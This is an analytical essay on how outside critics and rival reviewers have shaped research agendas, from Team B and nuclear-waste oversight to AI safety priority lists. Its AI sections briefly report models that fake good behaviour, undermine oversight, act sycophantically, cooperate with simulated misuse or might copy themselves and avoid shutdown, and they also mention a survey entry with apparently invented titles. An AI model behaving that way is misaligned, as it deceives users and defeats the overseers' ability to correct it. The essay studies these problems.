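Los Alamos had the knowledge to make the same offer. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, finds that they took different approaches despite essentially identical missions. One plausible reason is that a newcomer had to offer the military something the established laboratory did not, much as Kitcher's prize-seekers move to a less crowded line of work. Competition also made the two quarrel over the same contracts, as rivals for credit tend to do. A Livermore scientist joked in the 1980s that "the Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy," according to Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos.

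Livermore's boldness also caused problems. It fitted the Polaris warhead with a mechanical device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, but the device could jam, and by the mid-1960s officials believed that most warheads of one version would not have worked. Livermore and Los Alamos also designed bombs for the same customer, and neither had much reason to ask what would become of the plutonium-contaminated waste from bomb production. It is hard to say how much the country gained from the second laboratory, since nobody knows how long Los Alamos would have taken to offer a small warhead by itself.

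### Team B and its two quieter companions

In the 1970s the US government's main assessment of Soviet nuclear forces was a yearly National Intelligence Estimate, which the CIA wrote with other agencies. These estimates had a poor record. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the real number was 1,371. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would stop once they had enough missiles to deter an attack, and had given too little thought to whether those leaders might want to match or overtake the United States.

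The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the estimates were still too complacent. In August 1975 it proposed giving other experts the same secret data to see whether they would reach the same conclusions. William Colby, who ran the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the proposal in 1976. Others had raised the neglected question before the board did. The military services had dissented in the 1974 estimate, arguing that the Soviets foresaw a decisive shift in their favor. Pulcini shows in *Breaking the ONE* that officials had been asking for better analysis of Soviet intentions since the 1960s. One of them suggested a panel of inside and outside experts in 1966, but a colleague dismissed the idea by comparing it to a 1957 panel that had badly overestimated Soviet strength.

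In 1976, three outside panels each re-examined one subject: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defenses, or Soviet objectives. The panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became famous as Team B. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking whether the panel should act as a judge or an advocate. Officials told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

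Accounts differ on who chose the members. Pipes writes that the CIA recruited them, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) gives the advisory board an active role in the choice. Either way, the panel was heavily one-sided. Pipes took only two names from the CIA's list and proposed the rest himself, among them a former head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which had long taken a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA. In its report, which the CIA later released, the panel thanks the head of Air Force intelligence, one of the official estimate's strongest critics inside the government, for a briefing.

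The panel first met on 25 August and had until early November to finish. Its main criticism, a good one, was that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and so took for granted that both sides wanted only to deter an attack. Longino expects outside critics to expose shared background assumptions of this kind. But the panel then replaced this assumption with its own, that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war and that its economy would not hold it back.

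Garthoff later compared the panel's claims with what happened:

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire medium bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defense against ballistic missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-20 missiles, which had a shorter range | Serious concern that the Soviets would upgrade them to intercontinental range | They upgraded none |
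| Military effort | An intense buildup, with no sign of economic restraint | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The United States had no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without sound, and the panel found this ominous too. If the panel took missing evidence as a bad sign, probably no finding would have reassured it.

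Garthoff had helped to write official estimates in the 1950s and disliked Team B's politics, so he is not a neutral judge. But Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives to reach much the same conclusion in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Soviet planners had concentrated on missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike.

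Three senators on the committee wrote separately about the episode. Gary Hart called it a disguised political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that an exercise meant to find out why the estimates had gone wrong would naturally use people who had doubted them. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 should have consisted of skeptics about the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee refused to say which side was right, which he considered necessary for judging the quality of an estimate. He had a point, although nobody could have settled the question in 1978. *From the Archives* (2025), a collection of Cold War documents from the National Institute for Public Policy, still defends the exercise and warns that some of the old analytical habits persist.

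The Senate committee thought the two technical panels had gone better. Their members had a real exchange with the government's analysts, and the committee called these results the most rewarding. Podvig's figures on missile accuracy cast doubt on that verdict. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. Before 1976, the American estimate for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads was about 470 meters. The accuracy panel challenged it, and later estimates generally used about 400 meters, but the figure in Soviet records is 650 to 700 meters.

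The difference matters because the chance of destroying a missile silo depends steeply on accuracy. If a warhead destroys any silo within R meters, and half the warheads land within C meters of the target, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). If R is 300, the old estimate of 470 meters gives each warhead a chance of about 25%, the revised estimate gives 32%, and a figure in the middle of the Soviet range gives 13%. The challenge therefore increased the government analysts' overestimate of this chance from a factor of nearly two to a factor of two and a half.

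The panel may not have caused the revision, since Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence. Both sides overestimated the accuracy, and a civil exchange between competent people did not reveal the mistake. Much less information is available about the air-defense panel, and Garthoff sets both technical reports aside in a footnote.

Podvig and Garthoff also disagree about how much Team B changed. Podvig thinks it influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions, while Garthoff sees little direct effect beyond more cautious wording and a boost for the military agencies that already agreed with it. Team B's gloomy view fit a wider alarm about a "window of vulnerability", which helped to justify new American missiles. President Carter abolished the advisory board and the government did not repeat the experiment, although Pulcini reports that intelligence officials seriously considered adopting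 some of the panel's methods.

The committee noticed that the official estimate and Team B's both concentrated on military hardware and largely left out the rest of the world and forces that neither superpower controlled. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament, and fifteen years later the Soviet Union no longer existed. Garthoff concludes that the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

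### A watchdog for a waste repository

In the 1970s the federal government chose a site near Carlsbad, New Mexico, to bury plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lies 655 meters down in a bed of salt, and regulations require proof that it will contain the waste for 10,000 years, as the paper *Evaluation of the Long-Term Integrity of WIPP* explains. New Mexico had little expertise for checking the federal government's claims. In 1978 the state set up the Environmental Evaluation Group, a small team of scientists, with money from the US Department of Energy, which was building the repository.

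The department paid for the group's work but did not select its staff, choose its issues or approve its reports before publication, according to the Southwest Research and Information Center, a citizens' organization in New Mexico. The group published 90 technical reports and gave them away. A 1981 agreement required the department to help the state obtain the resources for an independent review, and a 1988 federal law moved the group to a state university, according to one of the group's reports (Channell 2002).

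The group's reports mostly concerned tests the department had not done or not done thoroughly enough. In 1981, at the state's urging, drillers deepened a test hole north of the center of the site and struck a large pocket of pressurized brine. If a future well went through the repository into such a pocket, the brine could carry waste to the surface. The department moved the planned waste rooms to the south. A few years later the group objected to the department's shipping container, which had a vent and only one layer of containment, and the department replaced it with a sealed container that had two layers.

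From 1984 the group also did its own monitoring of air, water and soil at the site and in nearby towns, according to a conference paper on twenty years of independent scientific work there. The repository did not receive any waste until 1999. The early start was useful because the region already had traces of radioactivity from weapons tests, including an underground explosion nearby in 1961. Without measurements from before the waste arrived, nobody could later have told a small leak from this earlier contamination.

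In 2004 the Energy Department cut the group's funds to $1.5 million when the group had staff for a $2 million budget, and the group had to close at the end of April, the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004) reported. The department blamed the group's financial management, according to Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*. The group was vulnerable because it had no line of its own in the federal budget and depended on the department's discretion. Nevada officials, who were fighting the department over a different repository, told the Las Vegas Sun that this was why they would never make a deal with the department.

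In February 2014 a drum of waste burst underground at the repository and released radioactive material, some of which reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate waste with an organic cat litter, and the mixture heated up. The accident shut the repository, which did not take waste again until 2017. The group had closed ten years before the accident, so nobody can say whether it would have asked what was in the drums. Its best-known work was on the rock, the transport of waste and the surroundings of the site.

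New Mexico still monitors the site through its own environment department, but data on the repository remain limited and hard for state and local officials to use, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *WIPP Lessons for State and Local Officials*.

### Copper canisters in Sweden

Swedish reactor owners pay fees into a waste disposal fund that has existed since 1982, according to the Nuclear Waste Fund's *History*. From 2005 the state also used the fund to pay environmental groups to follow the plans for a repository, so the industry's money supported its critics, but the state decided how it was spent. The most active groups were the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and MKG, an office that several groups run together to review nuclear waste policy.

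The owners' joint company, SKB, plans to seal spent fuel in copper-coated canisters that each hold two tonnes. It will place them 500 meters down in bedrock and surround them with a clay that swells when wet, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The plan's safety depends on the copper lasting at least 100,000 years. The water at that depth contains no dissolved oxygen, and according to textbook chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure water without oxygen. The reaction produces hydrogen and should stop as soon as a minute amount has built up.

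Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, challenged this in 1986. In his experiment, copper kept reacting with oxygen-free water and gave off much more hydrogen than expected. If he was right, the reaction could continue for as long as the surrounding clay and rock carried the hydrogen away. According to the campaign site nonuclear.se, independent laboratories eventually confirmed his result. SKB disputed the result, and Uppsala University researchers funded by the company found no corrosion beyond the trace amount that textbooks predict.

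Hultquist raised this disputed question almost twenty years before the environmental groups received any money from the fund. The groups kept it under discussion and brought it before a court.

On 23 January 2018 the Land and Environment Court (2018) advised the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB supplied evidence that it would be safe despite the remaining uncertainties about the canisters. The court listed corrosion in oxygen-free water first among these uncertainties, and also listed pitting caused by sulfide in the groundwater. According to a translation by MKG, it found the uncertainties too serious to conclude from SKB's analysis that the repository met the safety limit, but it did not rule that Hultquist had been right. The same day, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval (*Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*).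 Hultquist had died in 2016. On the day the court gave its advice, his colleagues visited his grave and left a note congratulating him on winning in the end.

The government gave SKB a chance to answer, and the company submitted a supplement in 2019. In January 2022 the government approved the repository. MKG called the decision irresponsible in *The Swedish government allows the nuclear industry to build an unsafe repository*. Six environmental organizations asked for a judicial review, partly because they considered the environmental assessment inadequate, according to the Swedish Courts' *Judgment in a case regarding judicial review*. The challenge did not stop the project, and a court granted the permit in October 2024.

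The dispute led to more evidence about copper and an official reply to the critics, but the critics were not satisfied. Both sides argued for years about waste from the existing reactors. By the time a court granted the permit, Sweden's government had promised a large expansion of nuclear power, and GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site* reports that the permit does not cover waste from any future program.

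### An ethics program inside the genome project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a fifteen-year, $3 billion effort to map and sequence human DNA. James Watson, its first leader at the National Institutes of Health, announced in reply to a reporter's question that 3 to 5 percent of the budget would pay for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the work. Planning reports for Congress and the National Research Council had already listed the main concerns in 1988, so Watson was funding research on known questions. The National Human Genome Research Institute's own account, NHGRI (2014), quotes the ELSI program's director as writing that the program started "almost as an afterthought".

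The program's early grants went mainly to work on privacy, discrimination, the use of genetic tests in medicine, and public understanding. Scholars studied whether insurers might turn people away because of their genes, well before most people could get genetic tests. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, but the law does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. Many other people had lobbied for the law, so it is hard to know how much the program contributed.

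Critics of the program say that it worked inside the project's assumptions. Its name refers to the "implications" of the research, meaning what follows from it once the research is taken as given. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) included a chapter on the program subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?". At the time some biologists thought that the genome project was a bad use of money. Someone could have studied whether the government would have prevented more disease by spending the $3 billion another way, but it would have been awkward to ask the genome project to fund that study.

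Dolan, Lee and Cho examine how the program began and ask whether policy in the public interest can exist inside a set-aside from the genome institute's budget. One reason for doubt is that the program's minimum funding depends on the size of that budget. Congress has required at least 5 percent of the institute's budget for outside research to go to the program since 1993, and in fiscal 2023 the program received $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). If that was exactly 5 percent, the budget for outside research was about $470 million. If the program's scholars had persuaded Congress to halve that budget, they would also have halved their own minimum.

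The fixed share's one great advantage is that it has lasted for over thirty years. The Environmental Evaluation Group was more independent but closed after twenty-six years.

### When critics get an answer

The arrangements differed in ways that seem to have affected the results:

| Case | Who chose the rivals or critics | Data and experiments | Who had to answer them | What happened to the money |
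|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | The laboratory's founders | Its own nuclear tests | The armed services could pick either laboratory's design | Permanent |
| Team B on Soviet objectives | The CIA, the president's advisory board and Pipes | The CIA's secret data | CIA analysts debated with it but could keep their estimate | Paid for a few months' work |
| Environmental Evaluation Group | The state of New Mexico | The department's data and its own monitoring | The department, under an agreement with the state | The department cut it, and the group closed in 2004 |
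| Swedish environmental groups | The groups themselves | The company's reports and independent scientists' experiments | The company, in a licensing case | Paid for work on one repository |
| Genome ethics program | The genome institute, through grants | Mostly scholarship and surveys | Nobody | Still at least 5 percent of the budget |

Team B made errors even though it saw everything that the official analysts saw. It could not collect new data, and the existing evidence fitted more than one interpretation of Soviet intentions. By contrast, New Mexico's scientists could argue for a borehole and examine what came up, and Hultquist could put copper in water and measure the gas. Such results are much harder to dismiss than a rival interpretation, even if the other side then disputes the measurement for thirty years.

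The obligation to answer was probably just as important. For decades SKB could treat Hultquist's claim as one more scientific disagreement. Once a court had listed copper corrosion as a reason to withhold its support, the company had to respond in writing before the government would decide. The genome scientists, by contrast, could ignore the ethics program's work without risking their grants. De Dreu and West found something similar in working teams, where minority dissent led to innovation only if members took part in decisions.

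Critics who get an answer may still be wrong. Team B got more attention than any of the others, with presidential backing, formal debates and front-page leaks, and most of its claims turned out to be wrong. Moynihan was right that a panel of doubters is a sensible way to test a consensus, but it was a mistake to recruit doubters of only one kind. Another panel might have suspected that the Soviet economy could not support the forces the CIA was predicting, and Bush would have learned more from the disagreement between the two panels than from either alone. The Senate committee instead wanted each panel to be broadly representative. That would make a panel fairer, but its members might compromise and leave out the unusual questions.

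Critics can be paid from the budget they criticize if somebody else controls the payments. The New Mexico group stayed independent for twenty-six years on the Energy Department's money, then lost its funding when the department changed its mind. The 1981 agreement had promised help in obtaining resources but set no amount. A sponsor who wants a critic to last would do better to provide several years' money at the start or let a third party set the amount. Prize contests for criticism avoid this dependence, but an entrant is unlikely to spend fifteen years measuring soil before any waste arrives.

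Few of these people raised a new question. Teller had argued for the hydrogen bomb for years before Livermore existed, the armed services had dissented before Team B met, and the genome project's planners had listed the ethical issues themselves. The New Mexico group probably came closest, because it asked for specific tests and measurements that the Energy Department had not planned. Rivals and paid critics mostly gave known questions the staff, time and official hearing they had lacked. Hultquist published his result in 1986, and it appeared in the court's list of conditions thirty-two years later.

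## Outside reviews of research agendas, with AI safety as the main case

The critics in those cases had years, but most people who review a research agenda get a few days. They attend a workshop, fill in a questionnaire or enter a contest, and the organizers turn their answers into a list. Some fields have produced enough of these lists for people to ask what became of them. Reviewers seem to have mostly ranked questions somebody had already asked, though a few reviews did better.

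### Expert lists of priorities

Ecologists often run such exercises. The organizers usually invite researchers, officials and conservation groups to send in questions, merge the duplicates, and hold discussions and votes until a manageable number remain. *A review and meta-analysis of collaborative research prioritization studies in ecology* (2020) covers 41 exercises that produced 2,031 priorities, or about fifty each. The priorities became less distinctive over time, and climate change, ecosystem services and protected areas kept recurring. Ecologists may have come to agree on what matters, or they may have been reading one another's lists, and as with the peer reviews that grew more alike, we can't tell which from the overlap.

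There was only weak evidence that the exercises had directly led to research, perhaps because most did not involve funders. Their main benefit may have been introducing people from different sectors to one another.

One list of research questions has had a proper follow-up. In 2008 a workshop of conservation scientists and practitioners, mostly from institutions in Western Europe and North America, chose 100 priority questions by vote. About ten years later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues revisited them in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They asked 222 people to rate the relevance of ten questions each, and measured research effort by counting the review articles on every question. The two measures correlated at only 0.29. Twenty-one questions scored above average on relevance and below average on research effort. Many of these concerned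 freshwater ecosystems, how social structures affect the way people treat nature, or the results of conservation projects.

All 21 are unworked questions, because the team looked only at questions already on the list. We can learn little from the number itself. If two roughly bell-shaped scores have a correlation of 0.29, about 20% of items will land above average on the first and below average on the second, whatever the subject. It is more useful to know which questions they were, but that depends on who answered. Respondents gave higher relevance scores to topics they knew well. Questions about new technologies, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored lowest on both familiarity and relevance. Jucker and colleagues doubted that conservationists thought technology unimportant, since drones and gene drives were attracting a lot of interest at the time.

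A question that nobody had noticed before starts at a disadvantage in any vote on research questions, because it is unfamiliar to everyone.

By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the 2008 list, and 70 of them did so to justify research on one of its topics. This is some evidence that the list influenced research, but a researcher who had already picked a topic would also have reason to cite a list that includes it.

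Health researchers often use a method called CHNRI, after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, in which experts submit ideas separately and others score them against agreed criteria. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that more than 3,000 experts submitted about 10,000 ideas in the first 50 exercises. The organizers put 4,282 forward for scoring and merged the rest with similar ideas or discarded them as poorly framed. A question that nobody has asked before may well sound poorly framed the first time, so the discarded ideas are probably the place to start when looking for overlooked questions.

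Nobody knows which kind of priority-setting exercise works best. *Lack of systematicity in research prioritisation processes* covers 416 studies and names four elements as essential: experts, stakeholders, a literature review and a way of ranking. Only one of the studies used all four. *Do We Need Systematic Reviews of Research Priority Setting?* adds that there is too little research on the effects of these exercises for a systematic review. Most evaluations look at how the organizers ran the process.

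### Prizes for criticism

A contest lets critics choose their own targets, within the rules. In 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell offered prizes for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates, which it uses to decide where donors' money will do the most good. It received 49 entries and split them into 100 suggestions. Two entries won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each and the other 39 got $500 each, for a total of $99,500. That is about $1,000 per suggestion, not counting staff time to read them.

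One winner, Noah Haber, argued that GiveWell did not account properly for uncertainty. If an evaluator ranks programs by estimated value, the top programs will tend to be those whose estimates happen to be too high, and poorly measured programs are the most likely to have got there by luck. Suppose that programs of a certain type are worth 6 units per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Program A has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and program B has an estimate of 11 with a standard error of 3. Combining each estimate with the average and spread for that type of program gives a best guess of 9.2 for A and 7.5 for B, so an evaluator who ignored uncertainty would wrongly fund B.

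GiveWell replied that people had raised this issue before and that it had never fully addressed it. It later published a plan for dealing with uncertainty, one of the posts collected in EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*. The contest therefore seems to have given some priority to a known but unresolved question. At least one entry raised an idea that GiveWell had not considered, about how common iron-deficiency anemia is in India. GiveWell looked into it but did not expect to change its view much.

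The other winning entry, on water treatment, was likely to change one estimate by 5 to 10%. Overall, GiveWell expected to shift some money between programs but not to add or drop any recommended charity. A bigger change was unlikely because the rules required each entry to propose a change to the existing cost-effectiveness analysis.

The criticism with the clearest effect on funding came before the contest. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued that GiveWell should assume the long-term benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell expected this change to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30% and thought it would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest.

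The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, held a broader contest in the same year. It drew 341 submissions, and the judges divided $120,000 among 31 of them. One judge, who read 170 entries, reports in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that they contained dozens of new points, but that most people made the same points, some dating back to 2011. Academics tended to criticize a version of the movement that was years out of date. Another panelist suspected that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the fewer concrete recommendations it made. If so, judges who want recommendations they can act on will tend to pass over the deepest criticism.

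*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a losing entry, argued that the movement relied heavily on very rich donors, in particular Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had failed to acknowledge the resulting conflicts of interest. When the organizers announced the winners, a reader asked why nobody had examined whether part of Bankman-Fried's fortune came from fees on scams and money laundering. FTX collapsed within weeks, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a forum user who was not speaking for the organizers said they understood that FTX had also paid for the contest.

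The entry did not predict the fraud, which many professional investors also missed. It did raise a closely related question, and one panelist recommended the entry to readers. The contest succeeded in collecting the question, but the judges ranked the entry below 31 others.

Contests about AI have had a similar record. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered first prizes of $50,000 for essays that challenged its views on AI. A staff member wrote in a comment on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the entries should not be seen as "collectively moving our views a ton". Outside the contest, the foundation gave a larger prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast risks to humanity. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge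 to its view of AI.

For both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the criticism that seemed to matter most came from a research group that had done the work before anyone offered a prize. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a sponsor might learn more by funding such groups than by holding a contest, if it gives them the independence and steady money that paid critics need. Open Philanthropy did recommend $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. It also asked the public to suggest new causes to support, and Coefficient Giving's *Cause Exploration Prizes* describes this as a trial, with no decision yet on whether to repeat it.

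### An international consensus on AI safety

The Singapore Consensus, organized by Singapore's government, is the best-known exercise for setting priorities in AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries could agree on. The writers started from the 2025 edition, which drew on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities. They sent drafts to a steering committee and to everyone at a two-day meeting in May 2026, then revised the text over several rounds of comments.

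They aimed to record points of broad agreement, which makes the result useful to governments and funders but makes the process a poor way to find anything unusual. A disputed question is unlikely to get through several rounds of comments from people on both sides. A question everyone had missed could get in only if somebody thought of it during the process and persuaded the others.

Casper and Mindermann list three priorities as critical after the events of the past year:

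- preventing and recovering from misuse, especially cyberattacks and AI-made sexual images of people who never consented;
- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and modify them and they are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models;
- testing and controlling models that can tell when they are being tested or that undermine oversight, and checking the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI.

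The contributors chose these items for their urgency and did not estimate how many people work on each. Incidents also prompted much of the updating of the list. The 2026 edition has a new main section on making society more resilient, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Suicides and other harm to vulnerable chatbot users prompted a call for quick, broad tests that would keep developers from releasing models with risks "that their developers are unaware of". This item is the closest to a search for unseen questions, but the contributors ask researchers to build such a search and did not carry one out themselves.

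In some areas they concluded that more research was not the main need. They say the science of preventing AI-generated abuse of children is fairly mature, and that the difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards. Many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. None listed an affiliation with the US government, xAI or DeepSeek. The scope excludes research on AI policy. The summary for policymakers has a heading for mental health but none for deskilling, one of the two neglected harms that Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for in conference papers.

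### Counting the work instead

A reviewer can also count what experts produce instead of considering what they recommend. A small research group does this in a yearly survey of technical AI safety, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The compilers processed every alignment paper they could find on the main preprint server, every post on a leading alignment forum and a year of Twitter posts. They collected over 2,000 links, kept about 700 and sorted them by research agenda. They describe the result as shallow because they are not specialists in most of what it covers and spent about two hours on each entry.

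The counts are very uneven. Forty-four outputs were about sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can understand, and 57 were attempts to make models misbehave. Six were about debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge; four were about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones; and three were about testing whether AI agents can copy themselves. The compilers also guessed that more than 500 full-time staff were working on the standard approach, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's behavior by training on its outputs.

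A low count can mean that an agenda is neglected, but it can also mean that the agenda is new or unpromising, or that companies are working on it privately, which the compilers would not have counted because they used only public information. They tried to include early, hard-to-describe ideas but say that they mostly failed, and captured the kind of work "you can write a paper on already". So the survey can point to known questions that nobody is working on, but it will miss most of those that nobody has noticed. The compilers left out misuse and, like the Singapore writers, policy. A question that falls between engineering and policy could therefore be missing from both documents.

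The survey's entry on overlooked ideas is based on the work of the company AE Studio. A commenter who called it "our work" pointed out that the entry's three outputs had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a web address that looked like a language model's placeholder. The commenter suspected that a model had written the titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers had promised to fix any errors readers reported. They told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had documented where they used language models.

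The links were right, so the count of three outputs is probably correct. A made-up critique is more serious in a review of an agenda, because a funder who sees an unresolved objection may decide that someone has already examined the idea and found it flawed. Someone who worked on the listed projects could spot the error at once, but only someone who works on whatever is missing could spot an omission as easily.

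### Looking for failures in common

Dung and Mai asked whether AI safety techniques would all fail together, rather than which technique deserved more work. AI developers increasingly rely on defense in depth, using several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they always fail in the same ones.

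Partial overlap also removes most of the benefit. If half of each safeguard's failures come from one condition that defeats all ten, the chance that they all fail is about 5%. The assumption shared by lines A and B reduced the value of a second team in much the same way.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

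| Technique | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favors the kind they rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | The same, with an AI system doing the rating according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 or 6 |
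| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easy ones for AI helpers, and the results train a stronger model | 2 to 4 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 to 3 |

The ranges reflect cases that the two researchers left undecided and a few where their table and their text disagree.

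The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They also share five weaknesses: sudden or extreme jumps in AI capability, models that learn early to fake good behavior, narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and good behavior that does not carry over to new situations. Adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization to human feedback would therefore remove none of its weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems, but they would probably reduce performance so much that companies would be reluctant to use them, which is one of the seven conditions.

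Of the seven techniques, debate and representation engineering complement each other best. The only weakness they clearly share is that good behavior in training may not carry over, a problem that threatens six of the seven. Dung and Mai therefore call for much more research on how models generalize and on combining debate with standard training. The yearly survey found only six outputs on debate, so this looks like a real gap, and Dung and Mai's argument explains why it matters.

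The two researchers knew of no earlier work dedicated to which alignment techniques share failures. If they are right, this is the closest any of these reviews came to finding an unseen question, though the idea is old in nuclear safety. They found it by comparing the items on the agenda with one another, which voting on each item separately would never involve.

The ratings are weak evidence. They come from two people who call their analysis exploratory and mark each technique only as exposed or not. Some marks are generous. Representation engineering counts as safe against extreme capabilities because it works on a model's internal mechanisms, which assumes researchers could still find the right ones. The paper leaves out monitoring and safety testing, so a developer's full set of safeguards may overlap less than the table suggests. The comparison also cannot reveal a condition that could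 defeat all seven techniques but is missing from its list of seven conditions.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests. OpenAI tested two Claude models for made-up facts, scheming and resistance to manipulation, among other things. It found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models more willing than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. All the models it studied from both companies, except OpenAI's o3, were sycophantic to some degree.

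The exchange was useful for coverage because each company checked the other's product for its own list of concerns. A rival that routinely tested for sycophancy might have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o a few months earlier. But the exchange did not reveal the gap in Anthropic's tests that the break-ins of 2026 exposed.

### The experts and the skeptics

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed that AI experts and successful forecasters disagree widely about the danger from AI. In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people to find out why. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

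The organizers did not expect to settle a question about 2100, so they asked the participants to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. Such a question needs an uncertain answer that both sides would take seriously. One of the best was whether an organization that tests AI models would conclude that a leading system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

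The organizers calculated that learning the answer to even that question could be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Neither side had moved much toward the other by the end, and the organizers did not think poor arguments or misunderstandings explained this. The two groups seemed to differ in how they judge unprecedented claims in general, such as how much weight to give a theoretical argument when there is no track record. It is hard to design an experiment that would settle that kind of dispute.

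The collaboration was still useful for drawing up a research agenda. It produced a ranked set of questions that both sides accepted as relevant, and it showed that answering the best of them would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Most of the questions concerned developments that people in the field were already watching, so this was another way of ranking known questions, by how much an answer would matter instead of by votes.

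The organizers also asked how likely AI was to cause a wider range of harms over the next thousand years: a large fall in population, very low well-being, or extinction. The skeptics' median answer was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. The two groups' estimates for the coming decades had differed by a factor of more than 150, but they nearly agreed on the chance that AI would eventually do great damage. An agenda based only on their argument about 2100 would have missed this near-agreement.

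## Do different AI systems propose different research questions?

Most of the reviewers, contest entrants and paid critics who have looked for gaps in research agendas have been people. A sponsor can now ask AI models to do the same, and asking ten of them costs little more than asking one. Ten lists would be more useful than one if the models noticed different things, but they might not, because developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. Several research groups have recently asked models for research ideas and measured how much the ideas vary. Different models usually produced somewhat more variety than one model asked repeatedly, but less than human researchers did. It is hard to say how much less, because the measures of variety are crude.

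### Counting distinct ideas

Researchers usually start by using an embedding model to convert each idea into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for two versions of the same idea and close to 0 for texts on unrelated subjects. The average over every pair in a set measures how similar the ideas are overall. Some researchers instead report a distance, one minus the similarity, so that a higher number means more variety.

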